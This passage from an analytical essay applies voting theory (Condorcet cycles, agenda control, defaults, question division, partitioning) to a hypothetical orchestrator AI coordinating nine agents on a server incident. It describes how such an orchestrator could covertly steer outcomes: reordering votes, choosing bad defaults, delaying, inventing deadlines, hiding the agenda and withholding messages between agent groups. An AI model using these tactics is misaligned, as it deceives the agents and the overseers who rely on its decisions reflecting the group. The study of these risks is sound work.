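The zero is an average over 108 sets. Under the amendment procedure, a single set without a Condorcet winner would have raised it to at least 0.6%, so all 108 must have had one. The right-hand column covers only 27 sets, most with 14 or more options. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that agenda control is typically impossible on real data, although 15.7% under the successive procedure is not negligible.

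Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, similarly found that most of their own 7,582 elections had a Condorcet winner. Their "voters" are mostly things like weekly tennis rankings, stages of the Tour de France and daily music charts. Many of these measure nearly the same thing at different times, so we would expect them to agree often.

Small groups may be more prone to cycles than these collections suggest. Andrew Myers, who runs a website for ranked polls, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Cycles also become more likely as the number of options grows. If voters rank the options at random, there is no Condorcet winner about 8% of the time with nine voters and three options, 8.4% with 25 voters and three options, and 47.5% with 25 voters and ten options. *Statistical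 Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three random voters, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches certainty as options are added. That is a weaker condition than having no Condorcet winner, and if the options in a cycle all lose to the same rival, the orchestrator can't change the winner by reordering the votes. Random rankings are also close to a worst case, since real voters share information and tastes.

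Whether a group of agents resembles random voters probably depends on why they disagree. Nine copies of one model that read the same logs will often rank the options alike. Agents with different specialities may rank them by different criteria, as benchmark metrics do. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats such metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters that rank language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. In 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, at least one trio of metrics produced a majority cycle among three models. Because the search tried every trio of metrics and needed only one cycle among many models, the count shows that conflicting criteria can easily produce cycles, but not how likely nine particular agents are to produce one.

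A language model may not have a consistent ranking of the options. If it votes on one pair at a time, a single agent can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found such inconsistency in models that compared texts in pairs. GPT-4o was less inconsistent than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict made pairwise ranking more accurate but also more inconsistent. The order of comparisons can change the outcome with such an agent, even when it is the only judge. But the orchestrator would find it harder to plan an agenda, because a ranking collected in advance might not predict how the agent votes on each pair.

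### Plans that vary in degree

Some decisions offer far more than three options. The agents might decide how many hours to investigate before acting and how many of the update's components to undo. Each possible plan is then a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane. Suppose each agent has an ideal plan and, of any two plans, prefers the one closer to it.

For choices like this, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that, except under very restrictive conditions, a chain of proposals leads from almost any option to almost any other, with each proposal beating the one before it by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the options form a space of two or more dimensions and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. It also assumes that each voter's preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in a plan makes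 only a tiny difference to its value.

Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that the chain fails if some point is unbeaten. Suppose voters prefer options closer to their ideal points, and an odd number of voters have different ideal points on a plane. A point is then unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters' ideal points pair off on opposite sides of it, each pair on a straight line through it. Three voters meet this condition only if their ideal points lie on one line.

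In the following example, three agents have ideal points that form a triangle. Agent 1 wants 3 hours of investigation and 2 components undone, agent 2 wants 11 hours and 2 components, and agent 3 wants 7 hours and 9 components. The right-hand columns show each plan's distance from each agent's ideal, counting one hour as the same distance as one component.

| Plan | Hours | Components | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents who prefer it to the plan above |
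|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 7 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | – |
| First proposal | 7 | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 13 | 5 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 2 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 1 | 12 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 1 and 3 |

Each proposal passes 2–1, and each agent votes sincerely. After three votes, the group has moved from a middling plan to one that acts after an hour and undoes 12 components, more than any agent wanted. All three agents are worse off than at the start. This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, since a chain of majority votes can end at a plan that everyone likes less than some alternative.

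We can see why there is always a next step by drawing a circle around each agent's ideal point that passes through the current plan. Each agent prefers any plan inside its circle to the current one, so two of the three agents would vote for any plan where two circles overlap. Chalkdust's *Order order* describes these overlaps as petals, which point in different directions because different pairs of agents want different changes. The orchestrator picks a proposal near the far end of one petal, and a new set of petals forms around it.

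Many writers call this the McKelvey–Schofield theorem because Norman Schofield published a related result in 1978, but Miller warns that people often confuse the two results. McKelvey's chain has to jump across the plane, as the proposals above do, whereas Schofield considered paths that move continuously. On a plane, continuous paths stay essentially within the region where no change would please everyone, which in this example is the triangle between the three ideal points.

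### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem has led to talk of "chaos" and all-powerful agenda setters. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out what such power would require. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to add any intermediate proposals, so controlling the order of a fixed list is not enough. Voters must either be sincere or learn of each proposal only when it comes up, because they could look ahead if they saw the whole agenda. They must also act on tiny differences. Agent 1 supports the third proposal only because it lies 10.2 from its ideal instead of 10.4, a gap that a language model could easily overlook.

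The starting plan's place in the voting order matters a great deal. Under normal Anglo-American procedure, the status quo (here, the starting plan) comes last, so any other outcome must beat it directly. In the example, the third proposal would face the starting plan in the final vote and lose 3–0.

Feld and colleagues also worked out how many votes a setter needs. Call a line a median line if no more than half the ideal points lie on either side of it. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. It marks the centre of opinion, and its radius *r* measures how far the voters are from the symmetry that would produce an unbeaten point. One vote can carry the group at most 2*r* further from the centre of the yolk. After *k* votes, a group that started at distance *d* from this centre can be no further away than

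*d* + 2*kr*

In the example, *r* is about 2.3 and *d* about 0.3, so two votes can take the group no further than 9.6 from the centre. The final plan is 9.7 away, so the orchestrator needed all three votes. But two votes are always enough to reach any plan closer to the centre than the current one.

Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, and extra voters to be more likely to shrink it than enlarge it. If so, an orchestrator would have less room to steer nine agents than three. It could still shift the outcome somewhat, but reaching an extreme plan would take a long series of proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other, and someone reading the log might well notice.

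### When the order gives no power

The theorem needs at least two dimensions. If the agents have to decide only how many hours to investigate, their preferences will probably be single-peaked, which means that the options lie on a line and each agent likes an option less the further it lies from that agent's favourite in either direction. Miller sets out the economist Duncan Black's theorem that, for such preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

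When the nine agents are ordered by the number of hours they want, the fifth agent's figure wins at least 5–4 against any other. The fifth agent and the four who want less time prefer it to any longer figure, and the fifth agent and the four who want more time prefer it to any shorter one. Majorities also can't form a cycle, so the orchestrator gains nothing by reordering the votes under the amendment procedure.

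With three options, preferences are single-peaked if at least one option is nobody's last choice, because that option can go in the middle of the line. In the cyclic example, each option is the last choice of three agents, so no arrangement works. In the example with the compromise, nobody ranks the patch last, so the preferences are single-peaked.

Yet in that same example, the order of votes under the successive procedure decided whether the group chose a patch or a rollback. Under that procedure, single-peaked preferences protect the group only if the agenda is also sensible. One safe rule is to vote each time on an option at either end of the line of remaining options, so that extreme options come before moderate ones. The group then rejects each extreme until it reaches the median agent's favourite. In the example, the first vote would be on either rolling back or waiting, and the group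 would end up choosing the patch in both cases.

Perfectly single-peaked preferences are rare. Boehmer and Schaar cite an earlier study that found most of the real elections it measured were far from single-peaked. Most elections in their own collection still had a Condorcet winner, so a group can evidently avoid cycles with much less agreement than single-peakedness requires. Options fall naturally along a line when agents estimate a quantity or choose a level of caution, but not when they choose among five unrelated explanations for a server fault.

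A single yes/no question avoids the problem whatever the agents' preferences, because two options need only one vote and there is no order to choose. With nine agents and no abstentions, one side must win. But a series of yes/no questions can bring the problem back. If the orchestrator asks "Shall we patch?" and moves to "Shall we roll back?" only after a no, it is running the successive procedure, and the question it asks first can determine the outcome.

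## Choosing the options, the default and the division of the question

With a single yes/no question, the orchestrator has no order of questions to choose, but it still writes the question and may also decide what happens if the agents say no. In the server case, it could ask the nine agents whether to undo the whole update and treat a no as a decision to leave the failing server alone. An agent that wants to undo half the update could not vote for that.

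### One proposal and a default

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies take-it-or-leave-it votes of this kind. In its model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a default, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The official wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want, and is the only one who can make a proposal.

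Suppose the nine agents have to decide how much of the update to undo, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 10 (all of it). The orchestrator wants 10. Each agent prefers whichever plan is closer to its own ideal, and the median agent's ideal is 5. If the default is 2, rejecting the proposal leaves the median agent 3 points from its ideal, so it votes for any proposal less than 3 points away, up to almost 8. The four agents who want to undo more than the median agent also prefer such a proposal to the default, so it gets at least five of the nine votes, a majority.

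| Default | Distance from the median agent's ideal | What the orchestrator can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Almost 10 |
| 2 | 3 | Almost 8 |
| 4 | 1 | Almost 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 |

In general, if the default *q* is below the median ideal *m*, the orchestrator can get a proposal of almost 2*m* − *q* passed. A worse default gives it more power because the agents can compare its proposal only with the default, so they will accept proposals they would reject if the default were better. Once the default is at 5 or above, a majority opposes any higher proposal, so the orchestrator's best option is to keep the default.

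These preferences are single-peaked, so 5 is a Condorcet winner, but the orchestrator never puts it on the agenda. The median agent can't get 5 by voting no either, because rejecting a proposal leads to the default rather than a better proposal.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve for a new one, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them would rather cut. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing to test their model on Oregon's school budgets. A district there needed its voters' consent only for spending above a legal base, which depended on its budget in 1916. The model predicts that districts with a small base, many of which faced a default of zero, would spend more than similar districts with a large one.

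The law normally fixes the default in such votes, so the official can't choose it. An orchestrator may be able to. If the developer never specified what happens after a failed vote, the orchestrator decides, and it can pick an outcome that most agents rate very low. It can also delay the vote while the default gets worse. Leaving the server alone may be tolerable at noon but much less so after three hours of failed payments, and the agents could then approve a more drastic plan.

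### New proposals after each vote

The official in Romer and Rosenthal's model makes only one proposal, but an orchestrator can often see how the agents voted before choosing its next one, much as the manager in Microsoft's Magentic pattern writes a new instruction after every round. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a proposer who works this way.

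Their process has a starting default and a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the proposer puts one option to a vote against the current default, and the majority's choice becomes the next default. The default after the last round is the decision. The voters are farsighted, meaning that they consider what later votes will lead to when they cast each vote. The proposer can't commit to future proposals in advance, so the voters expect it to propose whatever suits it best in each later round.

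*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, states the theorem for a finite list of options with no ties in anyone's ranking. With *m* options and at least *m* − 1 rounds, the proposer gets its favourite in every equilibrium, whatever the starting default, if and only if for every other option there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority of voters prefer to it. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better at any point by changing only their own plan. The theorem also assumes that each voter votes as if their vote will decide the result.

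The paper's example has four options and three voters. In the server case, three agents can stand for each voter:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Full rollback | Partial rollback | Patch | Wait |
| Agents 1–3 | Wait | Full rollback | Partial rollback | Patch |
| Agents 4–6 | Partial rollback | Patch | Wait | Full rollback |
| Agents 7–9 | Patch | Wait | Full rollback | Partial rollback |

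The starting default is to wait, and all nine agents prefer waiting to a full rollback. With three rounds, the orchestrator still gets the full rollback.

To see why, we can work backwards from the last round, when the orchestrator proposes its favourite among the options that beat the current default. Only the patch beats waiting, and only a partial rollback beats the patch. A full rollback beats a partial one. Each of these votes is 6–3. The agents can work this out too, so they know where each default will lead:

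| Current default | Decision with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Patch | Partial rollback | Full rollback |
| Patch | Partial rollback | Full rollback | Full rollback |
| Partial rollback | Full rollback | Full rollback | Full rollback |
| Full rollback | Full rollback | Full rollback | Full rollback |

In the first round the orchestrator proposes the patch. If the agents accept, the patch becomes the default with two rounds left, and the final decision will be a full rollback. If they refuse, waiting remains the default, and the final decision will be a partial rollback. Agents 1–3 and 7–9 prefer the full rollback to the partial one, so they vote for the patch, even though agents 1–3 rank it last. In the next two rounds the same six agents pass the partial rollback and then the full one, again choosing the final outcome they prefer.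 No agent has made a mistake, but the group ends up with a full rollback, which all nine like less than waiting.

Sincere agents would accept the same three proposals, though a different six would vote for each one. The orchestrator therefore doesn't need to know whether the agents are sincere or farsighted, as long as they are all the same type. Neither result covers a group that mixes the two.

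The orchestrator has this power over farsighted agents because it chooses each proposal in real time. If it had to announce a fixed list of proposals in advance, then by an older result of the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast, the best it could get here would be a partial rollback. It would propose the partial rollback first and the patch second. The agents would accept the partial rollback because refusing it would leave them with the patch.

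### When the condition fails

Ali and colleagues then change some of the majorities so that a partial rollback beats both waiting and a full rollback, and a full rollback beats the patch. No option that the orchestrator prefers to a partial rollback can win a majority against it, so the condition fails.

If waiting is the initial default, the orchestrator now gets a partial rollback however many rounds there are. If waiting is still the default in the last round, a partial rollback is the best proposal the orchestrator can get passed. In the round before, the agents know that they will get a partial rollback if they refuse a proposal, so they won't accept anything that leads to a full one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

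The orchestrator could get the full rollback if it could commit to proposing that first and the patch second. Refusing the full rollback would then lead to the patch, which a majority likes even less. Without a commitment, the agents know that after a refusal the orchestrator would propose a partial rollback instead of the patch. An orchestrator made of a few lines of code can make this commitment if the agents know what the code does. This would be harder for a language model that chooses each step as it goes, so the simpler orchestrator might have more power in this case.

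With a fixed list of options, the condition fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner that isn't the orchestrator's favourite, because no majority will replace it. Most of the real sets of rankings in the research on voting order had one, so an orchestrator limited to a short list would seldom have the full power in the theorem, although it might still gain something. On the 0–10 scale, for example, the condition fails because no majority will move from any plan between 5 and 10 to a higher one. With a default of 2, the orchestrator still gets almost 8, but it gets no more from twenty rounds than from one.

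Plans that vary along several dimensions give the orchestrator more scope. Ali and colleagues assume that everyone prefers plans closer to their own ideal. In two dimensions, such as hours of investigation and components to undo, the condition fails whenever the orchestrator's ideal lies outside the area that the agents' ideals enclose. In three or more dimensions, it almost always holds. It holds if no four ideal points, including the orchestrator's, lie in one plane (with more than three dimensions, this must be true for every set of three dimensions). The orchestrator can then get arbitrarily close to its ideal given enough rounds, even if the agents nearly agree with one another and its ideal is far from theirs.

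An orchestrator could therefore gain from bundling matters together. If the agents are deciding on hours and components, the orchestrator could add a third matter to the same proposals, such as how many customers to notify. This works even if the default on the new matter is already what the orchestrator wants. As with McKelvey's theorem, though, the agents must respond to small differences between plans, and getting very close to the orchestrator's ideal may take many rounds.

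The orchestrator needs far fewer rounds when the agents are dividing something that each of them wants, such as a budget of computing time for their own investigations. If a proposal needs *q* of *n* votes, and *q* is less than *n*, the orchestrator can get its favourite division within *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. With nine agents and simple majorities, three rounds are enough, because each proposal needs only five votes and the orchestrator can take the shares of four agents, then of four more, then of the last. If a proposal needs eight votes, the formula gives nine rounds. The method fails only under a unanimity rule, because every agent can then protect its own share.

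All of this depends on a known last round. If the orchestrator can keep making proposals indefinitely, farsighted agents are better protected. In the four-option example, the group would move from waiting to the patch and stop there. The agents would refuse a partial rollback, knowing that the orchestrator would next replace it with a full one, which a majority likes less than the patch. An orchestrator with several rounds left therefore has a reason to invent a deadline.

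### Dividing a question into linked parts

An orchestrator can break the question up instead of proposing answers. Suppose three agents have to judge whether a new release caused a fault, whether rolling back is safe, and whether to roll back. They agree that they should roll back if and only if the release caused the fault and rolling back is safe.

| | The release caused the fault | Rolling back is safe | Roll back |
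|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but most agents accept each premise, and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two together. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can arise in a court with three judges.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that decide such questions one at a time. Under List's main rule, the group follows its majority on each question unless that would contradict its earlier decisions, in which case it accepts what those decisions imply.

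| Order of questions | Free votes | Answer that the earlier votes force | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, safety, rollback | Cause yes, safety yes | Roll back | Roll back |
| Rollback, cause, safety | Rollback no, cause yes | Rolling back is not safe | Don't roll back |
| Rollback, safety, cause | Rollback no, safety yes | The release didn't cause the fault | Don't roll back |

The orchestrator can get either decision. If it wants to prevent a rollback, it can also choose which premise the group officially denies, even though two of the three agents accept that premise. This could matter later, for example if another team reads that rolling back is unsafe. If newer votes overrode older ones, the orchestrator would instead put its preferred question last.

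The order of votes can even commit a group to something that every member opposes. In another of List's examples, three ministers vote separately on increasing the education, health and defence budgets and on raising taxes. All three oppose a tax rise, and all three agree that the government can't increase all three budgets without one. Each spending increase has the support of two ministers. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise and have to drop whichever spending increase comes up last. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and are then bound to raise taxes.

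List proves that the order in which a group considers propositions can change its answer to a question if and only if its separate verdicts on the propositions are inconsistent in a way that affects that question. Changing how the group counts votes won't remove the problem entirely, because no method can give every member equal weight, accept any consistent set of individual views and settle every question while also reaching the same result in every order.

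A group can give up one of these requirements. For the three questions about the rollback, opposite decisions become impossible if each answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes. In the example, every majority is exactly two-thirds, so the group would reach no verdict. Majority voting also prevents opposite decisions if the agents can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no. The majority then agrees with the middle agent on every question. The three agents above can't be arranged this way.

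The orchestrator can also leave out the main question, as Dietrich (2016) shows in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*. In Dietrich's example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but two of the three members disagree. The chair removes that question and asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different pair of members says yes to each question, and together the two answers imply that prices will rise. In the server case, the orchestrator would ask only about the cause and the safety of a rollback, then act on the answers without a vote on the rollback itself.

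Dietrich asks which rules could resist this. At a minimum, changing the list of questions should never reverse the group's answer to a question that stays on the list. This requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on its members' answers to that question. For the three questions about the rollback, one rule that works is to answer yes only when every agent does, but a single doubtful agent could then block any rollback. A stricter requirement is that changing the list should also never reverse an answer that the group gives only by implication, as in the central bank example. If a list has more than one question, and the group must answer all of them consistently, the only rules that meet this requirement always copy the same member or always give the same answers.

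An orchestrator makes a similar choice when it turns a task into subtasks, although neither List nor Dietrich studied AI systems. It might have one set of agents investigate the cause and another check the safety of a rollback, then combine their findings itself. This makes each part easier to check, and the answers explain the decision. But the agents might never judge the conclusion themselves, and an orchestrator that has read their early opinions can tell whether asking about the parts or the whole will give the result it wants. If each subtask goes to a single agent, there are no majorities to conflict, and the theorems don't apply.

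### Sorting the options into two groups

When there are many options, an orchestrator may split them into batches, have the agents pick the best from each, and hold a final vote among the winners. De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro (2026), in *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections*, study the simplest version, with two batches of equal size. Each voter votes for its favourite option in each batch, and a final vote decides between the two winners.

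To give the person splitting the options the most power, they arrange the options in a circle and have each voter rank them clockwise from a random starting point. With 51 voters and 30 options, there is a more than 91% chance that every one of the 30 could win with the right split, without any voter changing its ranking. The person splitting the options needs to know how the rankings arise but doesn't need to see the votes.

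Suppose the options are numbered 1 to 30 around the circle, and the orchestrator wants option 1. It can sort them as follows:

- Options 25 to 30, just before the target, go in the other batch. Voters who start there have to pick someone from the target's batch too, and option 1 is the next name on their lists.
- Options 2 to 6, just after the target, go in the target's own batch. Voters who start at options 1 to 6 then all pick option 7 in the other batch.
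- The remaining options alternate between the two batches, which scatters their votes.

On average, option 1 gets about 12 of the 51 votes in its batch, and no rival there gets more than 3 or 4. Option 7 wins the other batch in the same way. In the final, only voters who start at options 2 to 7 prefer option 7, so option 1 wins by about 41 votes to 10. De Santis and colleagues prove that the best block size approaches a fifth of the options as the numbers of voters and options grow. More options make the manipulation easier because the target's opponents split their votes more ways.

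De Santis and colleagues present these circular rankings as an extreme case, not as a model of real voters. Agents that have read the same logs would probably agree far more, so the 91% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for a working system. Small groups can still be vulnerable. An earlier result that the paper cites implies that, in a knockout tournament where options meet in pairs, nine voters can have rankings that let any of eight options win with the right starting bracket.

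Splitting the options into batches can also change the result when there is no majority cycle. In the earlier example with nine agents, the patch beats both rolling back and waiting by 5–4, although only one agent ranks it first. Suppose the list also contains several options that everyone likes less. If the orchestrator puts the patch, the rollback and waiting in one batch, the patch gets a single vote and drops out. If it moves waiting to the other batch, the patch beats the rollback 5–4 and then beats waiting in the final. Under the amendment procedure, the patch would have won whatever the order of the votes.

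## Whether voters see through the agenda

When the nine agents in the cyclic example vote sincerely, the option that enters last wins, so the orchestrator picks the result by picking the order. The agents might do better if they thought ahead. Suppose each agent knows the full agenda and how the others rank the three options. The orchestrator first holds a vote between rolling back and patching, then one between the winner and waiting.

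The agents can reason backward from the last vote. No agent gains by voting against its own preference there, because no other vote follows. In that vote, waiting would beat rolling back but lose to patching, so choosing rolling back in the first vote leads to waiting.

| Agents | Ranking | First vote if sincere | First vote if farsighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Roll back, patch, wait | Roll back | Patch |
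| 4–6 | Patch, wait, roll back | Patch | Patch |
| 7–9 | Wait, roll back, patch | Roll back | Roll back |

Agents 1–3 give up on rolling back, which can't win, and vote for the patch to avoid waiting, their last choice. The patch wins the first vote 6–3 and then beats waiting. The other two orders work the same way:

| First vote | Enters last | Decision if sincere | Decision if farsighted |
|---|---|---|---|
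| Roll back or patch | Wait | Wait | Patch |
| Roll back or wait | Patch | Patch | Roll back |
| Patch or wait | Roll back | Roll back | Wait |

Foresight changes the decision in every row, but each option still wins in one of them. An orchestrator that wants the patch to win only has to put waiting, rather than the patch, last on the agenda. It can also still choose the outcome under the successive procedure, because farsighted agents in this group accept whichever option comes up first. If the patch comes up first, they know that rejecting it would lead to waiting, and six of them prefer the patch.

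The orchestrator can fail to get the patch if it misjudges whether the agents think ahead. If it keeps the patch for last and they all think ahead, they roll back. In a mixed group, the outcome depends on only three agents. When waiting comes last, agents 4–9 cast the same first vote whether or not they think ahead, so the patch wins if at least two of agents 1–3 think ahead. If each of these three does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a patch is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When the patch comes last, the outcome depends on agents 7–9 instead, and the chance is 1 − (3*p*² − 2*p*³). With *p* at 0.2, the patch wins about 90% of the time if it is kept for last. The worst case is *p* at 0.5, where the patch wins half the time in either order, compared with a third of the time in a random order.

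Foresight protects the group much better when there is a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with a compromise, sincere agents who voted on the patch first rejected it and ended up with a rollback. Farsighted agents would pass the patch 5–4, because the four who rank waiting first can see that rejecting it leads to a rollback, their last choice, so they join the one agent who ranks the patch first. In any series of two-way votes, farsighted agents will choose a Condorcet winner if it is on the agenda. A majority will choose it at the last vote where it is available, and a majority will refuse any earlier option that would shut it out.

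### What an agent has to know

To vote well, agents 1–3 need to know that waiting comes up last. If the patch came last instead, they would do best to vote sincerely, for rolling back over waiting. They also need to know which option would win each possible final vote. On a longer agenda, they must predict how the others will vote at every later step, including whether they are thinking ahead too.

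Bredereck and colleagues considered a bloc of voters who misreport their rankings to make one option win. Under the successive procedure, the bloc does best by ranking that option first, whatever the agenda, but under the amendment procedure, which false rankings succeed depends heavily on the agenda. An orchestrator that keeps the agenda secret therefore hampers such a bloc only under the amendment procedure.

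When there are three options and the agents know the procedure, they can work out the rest of the agenda from the first vote, so the orchestrator would have to hide something more. For example, it could present the choice between rolling back and waiting as the whole decision. Even perfectly farsighted agents would vote sincerely, because they would expect no further vote, and waiting would win. The orchestrator could then announce that a patch has become available and call another vote, which the patch would win.

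With more options, the orchestrator can choose each pair as it goes. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) studies a chair who builds a complete ranking from pairwise votes, and gives strategic voters in that process a reason to vote sincerely. No other way of voting is obviously better than sincere voting, whatever the chair and the other voters do, and every other way is obviously worse in some case. Agents who know the orchestrator's aim could still try to predict its next step, but as the theorem on real-time proposals showed, this may not protect them.

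### Experiments on human committees

People have faced agendas like these in real meetings and in laboratories. Plott and Levine (1978) began *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* with a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. The club planned to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine say they had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

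Levine and Plott applied a theory of how people vote between groups of options. Their model treats each member as following one of several decision rules at random, rather than assuming everyone is sincere or everyone is farsighted. One rule might be to vote for the group containing one's favourite option, and another to vote against the group containing one's least favourite. Laboratory experiments indicated that the club's decision was not an accident. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975), an earlier version of the work, calls the agenda "a major parameter in determining what a group will choose". By 1978 Levine and Plott still didn't know how wide a range of circumstances this covered.

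Later experiments tested whether voters look ahead. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* (Herzberg and Wilson, 1988) used a simplified agenda to test the common assumption that decision makers vote strategically, and its results contradicted the claim that they always do. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments* (Eckel and Holt, 1989), committees went through a fixed sequence of two-way votes. People voted sincerely at first and more strategically with experience. Holding several meetings with the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than announcing how many voters held each set of preferences.

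Eckel and Holt note that whoever sets the agenda can control the decision if they know whether members vote sincerely or strategically. An orchestrator therefore has trouble mainly while members are switching from one to the other. An agent that keeps no memory between runs starts each run with no experience of the committee, although it may have read about strategic voting in training.

### An administrator who can change only the procedure

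Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, came closest to testing an orchestrator's position. They acted as an administrator who wants a particular outcome but can't change the options, bribe anyone or vote. In each of two experiments, ten Caltech students chose among fifteen options without talking to one another. Each student earned between $0.17 and $2.50 per decision, depending on how high the chosen option was in the ranking the researchers had assigned them. Option A was a Condorcet winner, with six of the ten students preferring it in each pairwise comparison.

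The administrator divided the students into two subcommittees of five and gave each a list of seven options. Each subcommittee chose one option by proposing and voting on amendments, and then all ten students voted between the two choices. The administrator picked the members and lists so that its target would win in one subcommittee and the other subcommittee would choose an option that the target could beat.

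One of the targets was option K. In head-to-head votes of all ten students, K would have lost to eight of the other options, including A. The administrator put K and A on the same list and gave it to a subcommittee in which three of the five members ranked K above everything else on the list. The other subcommittee chose N, one of the two options that K could beat in a full vote. Each experiment ran this arrangement three times, and K won all six.

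With foresight, the three members who sent N to the final could have defeated the plan. All three preferred F, another option on their list, to K, and their votes were enough to send F instead. Under the assigned rankings, F would have beaten K 6–4 in the final. But they could hardly have worked this out, because they didn't know the others' preferences or which option the other subcommittee would send.

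In half the sessions, any member could second a proposal. In the other half, only the chair could, and the administrator appointed a chair whose first choice was the target.

| | Anyone can second | Only the chair can second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole committee chose the target | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Participants who thought the results reflected preferences | 80% | 25% |
| Participants who thought the process was fair | 55% | 15% |

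Random choice among fifteen options would select the target only about 7% of the time. The students thought the process was fairer when it steered them more reliably, perhaps because a chair's special powers are easier to notice than a routine-looking division into subcommittees.

The chair's power often failed because the chair could block a change but not force one. Once a subcommittee had settled on the chair's favourite, the chair could refuse to second any rival. But A was always an option in the subcommittee meant to produce the final winner, and if the members settled on A first, no majority wanted to leave it. Plott and Merlob had therefore expected about 12 hits in 30. The method was far more accurate when anyone could second, but it required knowing everyone's preferences and finding a suitable way to divide the members and options, which doesn't exist for every target.

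The students' votes fit the sincere theory well, with 94.5% of 1,505 votes on proposals going to the option the voter preferred. Most of the exceptions were votes to keep the starting option, which everyone ranked last, and these never blocked a change. Plott and Merlob warn that the administrator could lose control if members of the two subcommittees coordinated their votes. An orchestrator that carries all messages between two groups of agents could prevent this by withholding them.

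*Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2014) explains an advantage these experiments have over historical comparisons of political systems. The researcher sets the preferences and the rules, so if changing the rules changes the outcome, the researcher can attribute the difference to the rules. This control also makes the administrator's job easier than an orchestrator's, because the researchers knew each student's exact ranking, while an orchestrator would usually have to infer it.

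### When the chair orders separate proposals

Some agendas contain separate proposals, any number of which can pass. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) studied a case in which the chair should have no power if voters look ahead. Each committee had three members and voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave a different member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two.

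Selfish, farsighted members would reject all three proposals. Two of the three members lose from the last proposal, so they vote it down. Since helping to pass the second proposal can't win anyone votes for the last, the second fails too, and so does the first. The same reasoning applies whatever order the proposals come in. But if all three pass, each member gains 2 points, so members who trust one another can gain by trading votes.

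The experiment had 225 participants, and every committee voted for 12 periods. In one condition, a randomly selected member served as chair and chose the order of proposals. In the other, a computer shuffled them. When a chair set the order and all votes were visible, members voted for proposals that reduced their own points 75% of the time if the proposal came first, 51% if it came second and 28% if it came third. With secret votes, the figures were 45%, 32% and 20%. An early proposal gives its beneficiary time to return the favour. Chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of cases and last in 8%, and more of them chose the first position as the periods went on.

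Members placed last punished chairs who put their own proposals first. With secret votes, they supported the first proposal 19% of the time if it was the chair's and 48% if it was another member's. The gap was smaller with visible votes (60% and 76%). But members placed second supported the chair's proposal more often than another member's, so the punishment didn't stop chairs from putting themselves first. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members when votes were secret, which probably helped them keep support.

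The chair's power here depends on people knowing what the others want. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with an experiment by the economist Alessandra Casella, in which preferences were private and votes were secret. In that experiment, chairs used the order to signal their priorities instead of building coalitions. Agents that only want to find the right answer would have little to trade, but agents that represent different departments or customers might have more.

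### Language models as voters

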